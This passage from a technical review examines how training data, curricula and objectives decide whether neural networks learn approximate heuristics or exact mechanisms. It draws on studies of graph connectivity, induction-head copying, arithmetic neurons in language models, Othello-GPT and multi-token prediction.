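Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested the effect of learning a simple rule first. People learned to classify eight drawings of bugs as good or bad. A rule based on a single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. When the bugs came in random order, people who were following the rule in one block of training had learned the exceptions by the next block in 30.4% of cases, compared with 11.5% for people who were guessing or using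 any other strategy. This is consistent with the rule helping people learn the exceptions, but people who find the rule quickly may also be better at learning exceptions.

The researchers therefore controlled the order of the bugs. One group started with only rule-following bugs, and the share of exceptions gradually rose to half. In a final test, 65.3% of this group used the rule and its exceptions correctly, compared with 44.4% of those who saw the bugs in random order and 19.4% of those who started with many exceptions. All groups saw each bug equally often.

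Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. Some of the benefit came from having seen more exceptions recently, but about two thirds of it remained when every network finished training on the same mixture of bugs. These networks were not transformers, and their task was much simpler than predicting text because each bug had a fixed label.

As the networks learned the simple rule, their internal vectors lost much of the information about the other features, which weakened the gradient for learning the exceptions. In a second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues first trained some networks on a task that needed only one feature and others on a task that needed two. When the bugs then came in random order, the first group ended training with 70.8% accuracy on exceptions and the second with 73.8%. Starting with rule-following bugs and gradually adding exceptions helped the first group more.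 Rubruck and colleagues conclude that this order helps mainly by undoing the effects of an overly simple rule. Training on ordinary text lacks this remedy, since exceptions do not become steadily more common.

The clearest evidence that simple statistics delay better mechanisms is that models learn pairs faster when symbol counts are useless, although those data also have stronger correlations. Early learning had lasting effects in BERT after long suppression and in the competition between memorisation and induction heads, but in neither case did a simple heuristic permanently block a better mechanism under ordinary training. The evidence that early rules help is strongest where strategies share parts or where the training order later forces the learner to deal with exceptions. An early rule is therefore not harmful just because it is approximate.

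## Graph connectivity and copying: how training data select the mechanism

Qin and colleagues changed which grammar rule a model learned by changing the statements it had to copy. Two theoretical studies prove how training data can determine whether a simplified transformer learns an approximate or an exact mechanism. In one, the network identifies which nodes of a graph are connected, and in the other it copies a token from earlier in a sequence.

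### Which nodes are connected?

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave transformers a whole graph and asked whether a path joins each pair of nodes. Each graph had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with 8% probability. Such a graph has about 15 edges and is usually split into several disconnected pieces. On average, four of its nodes have no edges.

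They trained two-layer transformers on a billion of these graphs, using each graph once. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks nearly always got every pair right. But they almost never did so on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Changing the training settings or adding layers did not help.

An exact method uses the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ or if $i = j$, and 0 otherwise. The same entry of $A^k$ is the number of ways to get from $i$ to $j$ in $k$ steps, where staying in place counts as a step. This number is positive for all large enough $k$ if the two nodes are connected, and 0 for every $k$ if they are not.

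One heuristic is to treat two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. This often works on random graphs, because such nodes tend to be in the same large piece. The table compares the two methods on two separate chains, 1–2–3–4 and 5–6–7–8. The last column shows the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts, with each node counted as its own neighbour.

| Pair | Connected? | Entry of $A$ | Entry of $A^2$ | Entry of $A^3$ | Neighbour product |
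|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The heuristic gives nodes 2 and 6 the highest possible score although they are in different chains. Nodes 1 and 4 get the lowest score in the graph, so any threshold that accepts them accepts every pair. In two cliques of equal size, all pairs get the same score.

### How far each layer reaches

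Most of the theory concerns a simplified model called the disentangled transformer. It has only attention layers, and each layer appends its output to a node's vector instead of adding it, which makes information easier to trace.

At first, each node's vector lists its neighbours. With suitable weights, a node in the first layer attends to every node whose list overlaps with its own, which means every node up to two edges away. It then takes in those nodes' lists, which cover nodes up to three edges away. Each further layer triples the distance in the same way.

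The distance between two connected nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and a graph's diameter is the largest such distance. Ye and colleagues prove that a disentangled transformer with $L$ layers can get every pair right on all graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, which is 3 for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three. They also prove that no choice of non-negative weights can do better. If the graphs have enough nodes (23 is enough for two layers), the model makes a mistake on at least one graph of diameter $3^L+1$. If some layer links two unconnected nodes, the same error appears in a graph that also contains a chain of $3^L+1$ edges. If no layer does this, information travels at most $3^L$ edges, so the model cannot connect the two ends of such a chain.

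Trained networks had the same distance limits, even though training did not constrain their weights to be non-negative. Disentangled transformers with two and three layers reached 99% accuracy only on pairs up to 9 and 27 edges apart, respectively, and an ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. Two chains of ten nodes have a diameter of 9, so a two-layer network can solve them in principle, and its failure on them needs another explanation.

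### An algorithmic part and a heuristic part

Relabelling the nodes doesn't change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that a layer with non-negative weights treats all labellings alike only if its weight matrix has the form

$$W = U \otimes I + V \otimes J,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $U$ and $V$ are small matrices. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the small matrix multiplies its own copy of $I$ or $J$. Networks that started from random weights came close to this form without being forced into it.

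To see what the two parts do, take one entry of each, $u$ and $v$, and apply them to the neighbour lists. The attention score between nodes $i$ and $j$ is then

$$s_{ij} = u\,(A^2)_{ij} + v\,d_i d_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. The first term is one step of the exact method, and the second is the heuristic. With $u = v = 1$, nodes 2 and 6 in the example get a score of 9, while nodes 1 and 2, which share an edge, get only 8.

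Whether the heuristic part grows depends on a balance between pairs. Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives to $i$ and $j$ being connected, and let $D_{ij} \ge 0$ be the rate at which the model's output for that pair rises with $v$. For the loss in the theorem, the derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{dv} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\right],$$

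with $\alpha$ a positive constant. Unconnected pairs push $v$ down and connected pairs push it up. A connected pair with a probability of 99% has a factor of only 0.01, but one with a probability of 5% has a factor of 19.

Early in training, most connected pairs have low probabilities, so both parts of the weights grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. The algorithmic part then predicts the pairs within its reach almost perfectly, and those pairs stop strengthening the heuristic. If all the training graphs are within capacity, the unconnected pairs can then drive $v$ to zero. Connected pairs beyond capacity keep pushing $v$ up, because the algorithmic part cannot raise their probability.

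To conclude that the heuristic vanishes, the theorem assumes that the push from unconnected pairs outweighs the push from connected ones. It does not derive this from the share of large graphs in the data. Its result on graphs beyond capacity covers only graphs in a single piece, and by a rough calculation, at most about 2% of the 20-node training graphs are. In the rest, long paths and separate pieces push in opposite directions, and either could outweigh the other.

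The loss may also exaggerate the influence of long paths. Under the logistic loss used earlier for two-answer choices, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the score could not exceed 1 in size. Here the gradient grows without limit as $\phi_{ij}$ approaches zero, and the proof needs a small lower bound on the probability to keep it finite. This could matter because pairs beyond capacity can be very rare. If one component of a 20-node graph is a chain of 11 nodes, only one of the graph's 190 pairs is connected at a distance above 9.

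### When the mixture has the lowest loss

A heuristic that covers pairs beyond the model's capacity isn't necessarily harmful, because it can lower the loss where the exact method, limited to a fixed number of layers, can't. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a related model, which applies the same attention layer $K$ times and is trained on a squared error.

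Under their assumptions, training converges to an output that mixes the graph calculation, with weight $w$, and the same constant answer for every pair, with weight $1-w$. The best weight is

$$w = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\delta}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average number of separate pieces beyond the first, and $\delta$ is the average error left in the graph calculation after $K$ rounds. If $\delta$ is a ninth of $\kappa$, the weight is 0.9, and it reaches 1 only if no error remains. Within the family of solutions considered, the mixture minimises the loss, so more training would not remove it.

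The constant part causes errors when the trained layer runs for more rounds than in training. Extra rounds let information travel further, but they also weaken the graph calculation relative to the constant, until the model treats separate pieces of the graph as connected. In one example, a layer trained with three rounds on chains of four nodes solved chains of 16 nodes when run for six rounds, but failed with fewer or more.

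### Training only on graphs within capacity

The theory suggests fixing this by removing the training graphs that the network cannot solve exactly. Ye and colleagues first tried this on a one-layer disentangled transformer, whose capacity is 3. When they trained it only on graphs of diameter up to 3, the algorithmic part came to account for nearly all the weights, and the heuristic part did not grow.

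The training data had to include the hardest graphs the network could solve. With a limit of 2 instead of 3, the network failed on longer chains, and with a limit of 4 it struggled to learn the exact method. The filter could let through a small share of graphs beyond the network's capacity, and the network still got separate chains right as long as the algorithmic part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

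The remedy also worked on the ordinary two-layer transformer. Trained on 20-node graphs of diameter up to 9, it solved the two chains of ten nodes, which the same network could not do after training on unfiltered graphs. It also did better on the two cliques.

This comes close to blocking, since the heuristic persisted through a million training steps and the same network learned a better mechanism from other data. But the unfiltered data contain pairs that the better mechanism cannot handle in two layers, so it may not have the lower loss on those data. It is better because it is correct on unusual graphs, though it still fails on paths longer than 9.

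Capacity doesn't explain every failure. A three-layer network can handle paths of up to 27 edges, and the shortest path between any two connected nodes in a 20-node graph has at most 19, so every training graph was within its capacity. Yet adding layers did not make the networks generalise. This could be because the training data lacked graphs at the limit of the deeper networks' capacity, which is also why the one-layer network trained on diameters up to 2 failed.

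It is also less certain what the ordinary transformers were computing when they failed, because Ye and colleagues measured the algorithmic and heuristic parts only in disentangled networks. For ordinary transformers, the evidence is that they fail on the graphs where counting neighbours fails and improve with the filter that follows from the theory. These transformers also differed from language models in having one attention head per layer, attention that was not restricted to earlier positions, and a whole row of the adjacency matrix as each input token.

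Other graph studies also find that the choice of training data matters. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar et al., 2025) found that small transformers could learn to search a graph given the right training distribution. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a similar result for two-layer transformers that write out each step of a search, again with suitably chosen data. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), the transformers had to learn a graph from separate examples of node pairs instead of reading it in the input. They did well on low-dimensional grids and badly on graphs made of many separate chains. Larger graphs helped more than larger models.

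Applying the filter to language models would be difficult. A graph's diameter is easy to compute, but there is no comparable measure of whether a model has the capacity to predict a given word. The loss here averages over pairs of nodes in one kind of problem, whereas a language model's loss averages over many kinds of tokens. A language model could also follow longer paths by writing out intermediate steps, which Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded.

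### Copying by content or by position

In the graph task, the exact method could not handle some of the training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which both mechanisms are right on every training example, so which one the model learns depends on how quickly each develops.

Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, and the network has to predict the token after the second trigger by copying the one after the first. With X as the trigger, the answer to `k d m X h r b s X` is h. An induction head can solve this task.

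In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. In the example, $\ell$ is 3. The second trigger is then at position $2\ell+3$ and the answer at position $\ell+2$, so the network can find the answer from position alone. For a trigger at position 9, it can learn to copy the token at position 5. This positional shortcut fails when the first trigger moves. In `k X h d m r b s X`, the right answer is still h, but position 5 now holds m.

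Kawata and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer whose input at each position contains the token, its position and the previous token. An induction head normally needs two layers, but supplying the previous token replaces the first. They train the model with one large gradient step on the weights that turn attended tokens into an output, followed by one on the weights that determine attention.

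At the start, attention is spread evenly over the sequence, so each token of a longer sequence gets a smaller share and produces a weaker update. The strength of the update is roughly proportional to $1/\ell$. Every sequence strengthens two links. One leads from the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer, and is different for each value of $\ell$. The other leads from a trigger to whatever follows its earlier occurrence, and is the same for all values of $\ell$. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of filler length $\ell$ in training, the strongest positional link relative to the shared one is

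$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

Kawata and colleagues call this the max-sum ratio. If every sequence has three filler tokens in each stretch, there is only one positional link and $R = 1$. If the lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, then

$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+1/5+1/6+1/7+1/8} \approx 0.27.$$

The range is not all that matters, as the table shows.

| Filler lengths in training | Max-sum ratio |
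|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally common | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18, equally common | 0.20 |
| 3 to 8, with probability proportional to length | 0.17 |

Several triggers make the induction head harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own link and appears in only some of the sequences. With $N$ triggers, the theorem gives two thresholds, both proportional to $1/N$. Below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly wherever the first trigger is, and above the higher one, it fails on some sequences.

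If the lengths are equally common and start at 1, the ratio falls only with the logarithm of the longest length, so the range has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers, $N$. If the lengths start at around $N$, a range of about $N$ lengths is enough, but longer sequences take more compute. Kawata and colleagues show that using the lengths 1 to $N$, with probabilities proportional to length, brings the ratio down to $1/N$ with the least compute. For three triggers, those probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

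In the copying task, averaging over examples favours the better mechanism, because every length supports the induction head while only one length supports each positional link. But in the graph task, averaging could preserve the heuristic, because all connected pairs beyond the model's capacity supported it. With the same form of loss, the mechanism learned can therefore depend on the data, just as it depended on the starting weights in sorting and on the shortcut's reliability in parity.

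### Tests with the first trigger moved

Kawata and colleagues tested the one-layer network on sequences of the same lengths as in training, but with the first trigger in a different place. Accuracy tended to rise as the range of training lengths grew, and more triggers required a wider range, as the theory predicts. Many errors matched the shortcut. The network often copied the token halfway along the sequence, where the answer would have been in training. In other cases it copied from the position that was correct for the shortest training sequences, which produce the strongest positional link.

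The attention weights showed both mechanisms in the same network. With two triggers and a filler length that was always 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was strong and the trigger links were weak. When the filler length varied from 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the trigger links dominated.

They also trained a three-layer transformer in a more usual way, updating all its weights together over many steps and not supplying the previous token. More varied lengths again improved accuracy on the moved triggers, but more gradually. These runs stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so they don't show whether a network that relied on position would have switched to an induction head later. The training data would have done little to cause a switch, since copying by position gives the right answer on every training sequence.

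## Arithmetic and Othello inside trained models

In the copying task, one small network could contain both a positional shortcut and an induction head. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to contain far more partial mechanisms, even for a single task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied short arithmetic in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and their combined effect produces the answer.

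A neuron here is one unit of the small network that follows attention in each layer. When active, it adds a fixed vector to the vector at its token position, which can raise the scores of particular output tokens.

### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

The prompt "226 - 68 =" has four tokens, because Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000. The answer, 158, is also one token, so the model has to finish the calculation in a single pass through its 32 layers.

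Neurons in the first layer add information about each number. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the second half of the network works out the answer.

One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one number, such as 226 being even, and often prepare information for later neurons instead of raising an answer's score directly. Many neurons stay inactive during this subtraction. One of these responds when the two numbers are equal and raises the score of 0. Another responds when the result is a multiple of 8, which 158 is not.

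A few such patterns can together pick out 158, even though none does so alone. Suppose a model has four rules: the result is between 150 and 180, it is even, it ends in 8, and its tens digit is 5. Each rule adds 3 to the score of every number from 0 to 999 that fits it. Only 158 fits all four. Fifteen numbers, including 156, 168 and 258, fit three, and hundreds fit one or two. The model gives 158 a probability of 47%, far more than any other number. If twice as many neurons implement each rule, so that each rule adds 6 instead of 3, the probability rises to 96%.

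### Do these neurons produce the answers?

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, using only problems the model gets right. They then replaced the activations of everything else with averages. The remaining circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, meaning it preserved 96% of the relative score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough in the second half of the model.

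A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple pattern. Matching was easy, because there were many patterns to choose from and a match required only a 60% overlap between the inputs that fit the pattern and those that activated the neuron most. Removing neurons is a better test. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They also used only the numbers in each problem to choose which neurons to remove, and this lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

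The model's mistakes do not seem to come from missing rules. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less in total. Some failed to respond to inputs that fit their pattern, and others gave the right answer too little support.

### What the training checkpoints show

Nikankin and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the study found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced.

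This is weak evidence that heuristics come first. The analysis starts at step 23,000 because earlier versions were not good enough at arithmetic, so it leaves out the period in which a first mechanism would have formed. Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. The model did not later switch to an exact mechanism, but we can't tell whether a more capable one would have.

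### An approximate size and an exact last digit

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One computes an approximate sum of about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95, but 7 away from 85 and 13 away from 105. The model doesn't need to represent the carry from 6 + 9, because the estimate determines the tens digit. If the estimate is too far off, the answer will be wrong by ten, but its last digit will still be right.

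The approximate size of an answer may also emerge in earlier layers than its exact value. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) converted the internal vectors at every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers, into predictions. On larger sums, numbers of roughly the right size appeared at layer 28, but the correct result became a likely prediction only around layers 35 to 40.

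A single compact method could also produce these patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, explains that the helix combines a straight line, which tracks a number's size, with several cycles, including one that repeats every ten numbers and another that repeats every two. When Kantamneni and Tegmark changed a model's activations to match another number's helix, the output changed accordingly.

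They propose that models add by combining these helices, much like adding times on a clock. On the cycle of ten, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, and the half turn represents 5, the last digit of the sum. A neuron that reads this cycle would seem to follow a rule about last digits, and one that reads the straight line would seem to follow a rule about ranges. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such cycles but think they are only part of the mechanism. The two accounts could therefore describe many of the same neurons, and the disagreement is partly about whether one short description covers them all.

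### Carries as a noisy estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carries in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that gives each digit its own token. The model added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the sum from left to right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, the potential is

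$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, the potential is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, so the carry is clearly 1. For 147 + 255, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which is barely enough for a carry. The model's estimate is noisy, so most errors should occur when the potential is close to a whole number.

The errors did follow this pattern, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the same noise applied to our example, the model would miss the carry about 34% of the time in 147 + 255 and almost never in 147 + 293. The one-column rule also has trouble with 147 + 255.

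This mechanism uses every column, as exact addition does, but its precision is limited. With ten columns to the right, it may have to distinguish 0.9999999999 from 1. Each further column requires ten times the precision, although such close cases also become rarer. A model with this mechanism could become more accurate on ordinary sums just by reducing its noise, without learning another rule.

Wen and colleagues also used probes to recover the column sum and the carry from the final layer. Combining the two gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the recovered carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the larger source of error.

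They could also change the output by moving an internal vector towards the average vector for the next higher carry. However, in the final layer this also moves the vector towards the next higher digit, so the changed output is not strong evidence that the model computes a carry potential. The link between the potential and the errors is better evidence.

### The same neurons for numerals, words and code

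Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small Llama models the same problems as numerals, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. Keeping only these neurons in the later layers preserved most of the arithmetic, and removing them badly damaged it.

The models still did better in some formats than in others. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% as numerals and 65.3% as word problems. When a model got a problem right in one format and wrong in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

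They conclude that failures come from how strongly the shared neurons respond, rather than from a separate mechanism for each format. But the neurons are in layers where the model has largely computed the answer, so the copied activations may simply carry the answer to the same problem. The repair shows that the formats share a late stage of processing, but they may not share the whole calculation. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though the types overlapped substantially.

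If one set of neurons handles numerals, words and code, all three kinds of text help to train it. An exact mechanism that worked in only one format would get less training signal.

### Long additions in frontier models

Short sums test what a model can do in one pass. In a long sum, the model makes a new pass for every token of the answer, and each pass can introduce an error. Most errors in the long sums that Bie and colleagues set were of two kinds.

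The first consists of the familiar errors next to columns that sum to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry, which Bie and colleagues call close carry errors. These are the cases with a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. Noisy estimates would therefore explain these errors in larger models too, although Wen and colleagues did not test them.

The second is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left would add 5,555,550 and 123,456 to get 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum, a match that would rarely happen by chance.

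| Model | Errors of these two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

Close carry errors usually change only a few digits, while misaligning the numbers can ruin the whole answer. Misalignment depends on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes and was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, it typically shifted them by three places, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to read single digits, shifted them by one.

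These errors are failures of more than one mechanism. A model could handle carries perfectly and still add the wrong digits together. Accuracy also did not fall steadily with length, as we might expect if a model applied one procedure with a fixed chance of error at each step.

The tested models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. The prompt also asked for only the answer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, usually by writing a short program. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the program or miscopied the result.

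### Addition worked out in writing

Written steps can replace a model's usual way of adding with a more regular one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer, assuming the model uses the same method at every length. The formula fitted ordinary addition by DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The proposed explanation is that Gemini Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

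To test this, the researchers prompted the models to split each number into a list of digits and follow a fixed procedure, writing out every step. They avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to use methods they had already learned. The formula then fitted all three models. This supports the explanation, although the new prompt also changed the length of their outputs.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) examined how later stages of training affect written addition. He compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two to six digits. The first had learned from example answers, the second also from preferences between answers, and the third also from rewards for answers that a program could check.

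Probes recovered the carries about equally well from the first and third versions. Only the third version was significantly more accurate with written steps than without them. It gained 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly more than the first version gained. These comparisons include only problems on which the model finished its answer both with and without written steps, and the third version often failed to do so on six-digit sums.

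The versions differed most clearly in the steps they wrote. When Dalton gave each version's written steps to the others, all three were most accurate with the steps from the third version. The later training may therefore have improved the written procedure more than the internal mechanism. It is unclear whether the versions calculated from the steps they were given or just copied a result from them.

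Dalton also tried to change a carry inside the model to see whether only the digit that should change did. One method succeeded in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the third, and another never succeeded. The carry information may be spread across many parts of the model, or the model may not use the form that the probes found.

### Othello by local rules

Nikankin and colleagues compare their results with 2024 research on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves, without seeing a board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

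Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could recover the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. When they changed the activations so that the probes indicated a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board. The network therefore tracks the board, and the 2024 research examined how it does so.

The researchers found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One is roughly that if a disc was just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to a particular player. This rule sometimes gives the wrong owner, and later layers correct the error. The network's estimate of who owned a square went up and down over several layers before settling.

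The researchers counted 1,036 possible patterns of discs that make a move legal. Neurons in three of the middle layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing such a neuron usually lowered the probability of the corresponding move, but only by about 1.5% on average. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability by about 15%, so those neurons make the move less likely.

With this collection of rules, the network's top prediction is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it does not.

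### Could many rules be one algorithm?

A transformer processes all the moves of an Othello game in parallel, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. This makes it hard to track the board by updating it after every move, because by the time the network has worked out the board after move 19, it has few layers left in which to use that board for move 20. It therefore has to combine partial information about many earlier moves at once. Rules that are usually right, followed by corrections, may be a sensible way to do this.

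The long list of neurons for legal moves could similarly be a short algorithm repeated in parallel, much as a digital adder repeats the same circuit for every digit. A person can state the rule for legal moves in one sentence, but the network has to check every square in the same pass. Even if it used one general test, it would need many copies of that test for different squares and directions.

On this view, the test is whether a short description generates all the rules and would also generate the rules for a larger problem. Counting neurons is not enough to tell. Any computation can be broken down into enough simple rules, so calling a model a "bag of heuristics" explains little unless it leads to a prediction that would not follow from a compact algorithm.

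Researchers could test for a compact algorithm by rotating or reflecting the Othello board. Such an algorithm should treat equivalent positions alike, while separately learned rules should work better in some orientations than in others, especially if some orientations are rare in the training games. Researchers could also leave certain patterns out of training. A general rule would still cover them, but a model that learns a separate neuron for each pattern would have no examples from which to learn the missing ones.

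Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, offer another test. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in text, while a shift of one is the simplest. Researchers found that GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, which their frequency would explain, but also better at shifts of one than their frequency would predict. That suggests a mixture of memorised cases and a general procedure. But a few rules that each move a letter by one place could produce the same result if the model can combine them, and the two explanations would then be hard to tell apart.

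In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that parallel mechanisms of uneven quality can make a model more robust and accurate. They also point out that a model may contain a sound procedure and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweigh it. They suggest judging a model by whether it contains sound mechanisms, uses them on the right inputs and lets them determine the output. A collection of heuristics could meet this standard on short sums and fail it on long ones.

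### From finding heuristics to explaining them

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them instead of developing better ones. Their experiments do not test this, because they include no comparable model that learned without those strategies.

Training on average loss could well do little to improve Llama3-8B's addition, since the model already gets 97% of short additions right and the remaining errors would hardly affect an average over all tokens. But this doesn't show that the model could have learned an exact mechanism. The small transformers that failed at four-digit multiplication didn't learn the exact method, even though doing so would have reduced their loss substantially.

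The models also have to answer in one pass, and tokens that contain several digits don't separate the digits into the columns that column-by-column arithmetic needs. Either constraint could favour heuristics whatever the training objective. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

Interpretability methods can favour heuristics too, because researchers look for patterns they can recognise, and a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" is easier to recognise than one step of an unfamiliar algorithm. The 9% of important neurons that matched no pattern could implement other heuristics or be parts of something else.

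A direct test would start from an early checkpoint and suppress the heuristic neurons while training continued on the same text. If an exact mechanism developed sooner than in a copy trained without the suppression, the heuristics had delayed it. If new heuristics developed instead, the text, the architecture or the objective probably favours them, regardless of which neurons learn them first.

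## Training objectives that look further ahead or reward whole answers

Another way to test whether the per-token loss favours approximate mechanisms is to change the objective but keep the model and data the same. If the loss is responsible, the network should learn a different mechanism, not just score higher. The running-sum target that made four-digit multiplication learnable is one such change, but someone had to work out the intermediate results. The objectives below mostly take their targets from the training text, the model's own states or a check of the final answer instead.

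### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, a model has $k$ output heads on top of the same layers. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the token after that, and so on. If $p_{\theta,m}$ stands for the probabilities from head $m$, the loss is

$$L_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta,m}(t_{i+m}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i).$$

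With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token training. For larger $k$ the loss is still an average over tokens, and the model still predicts from the true preceding tokens. In the experiments in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, only the first head generates the answers after training, so the models produce text in the same way and differ in what they have learned.

The researchers trained transformers with 16 million parameters on the path-star task, using two arms of five nodes. With ordinary training, the models' accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the number of examples. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

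The second head makes it useful to work backwards from the target. In the earlier graph, the answer was 7, 90, 16, 43, 65. After 16, the second head has to predict 65, which it can copy from the statement of the target. After 90, it has to predict 43, which is two look-ups forward from 90 but only one back from the target. After 7, it has to predict 16, which is two look-ups back from the target. The hard first step, from 7 to 90, takes three look-ups back. The extra predictions therefore supply the kind of easier problems that Frydenlund found missing from the original task, although the first head can still use the shortcut on every node after 90.

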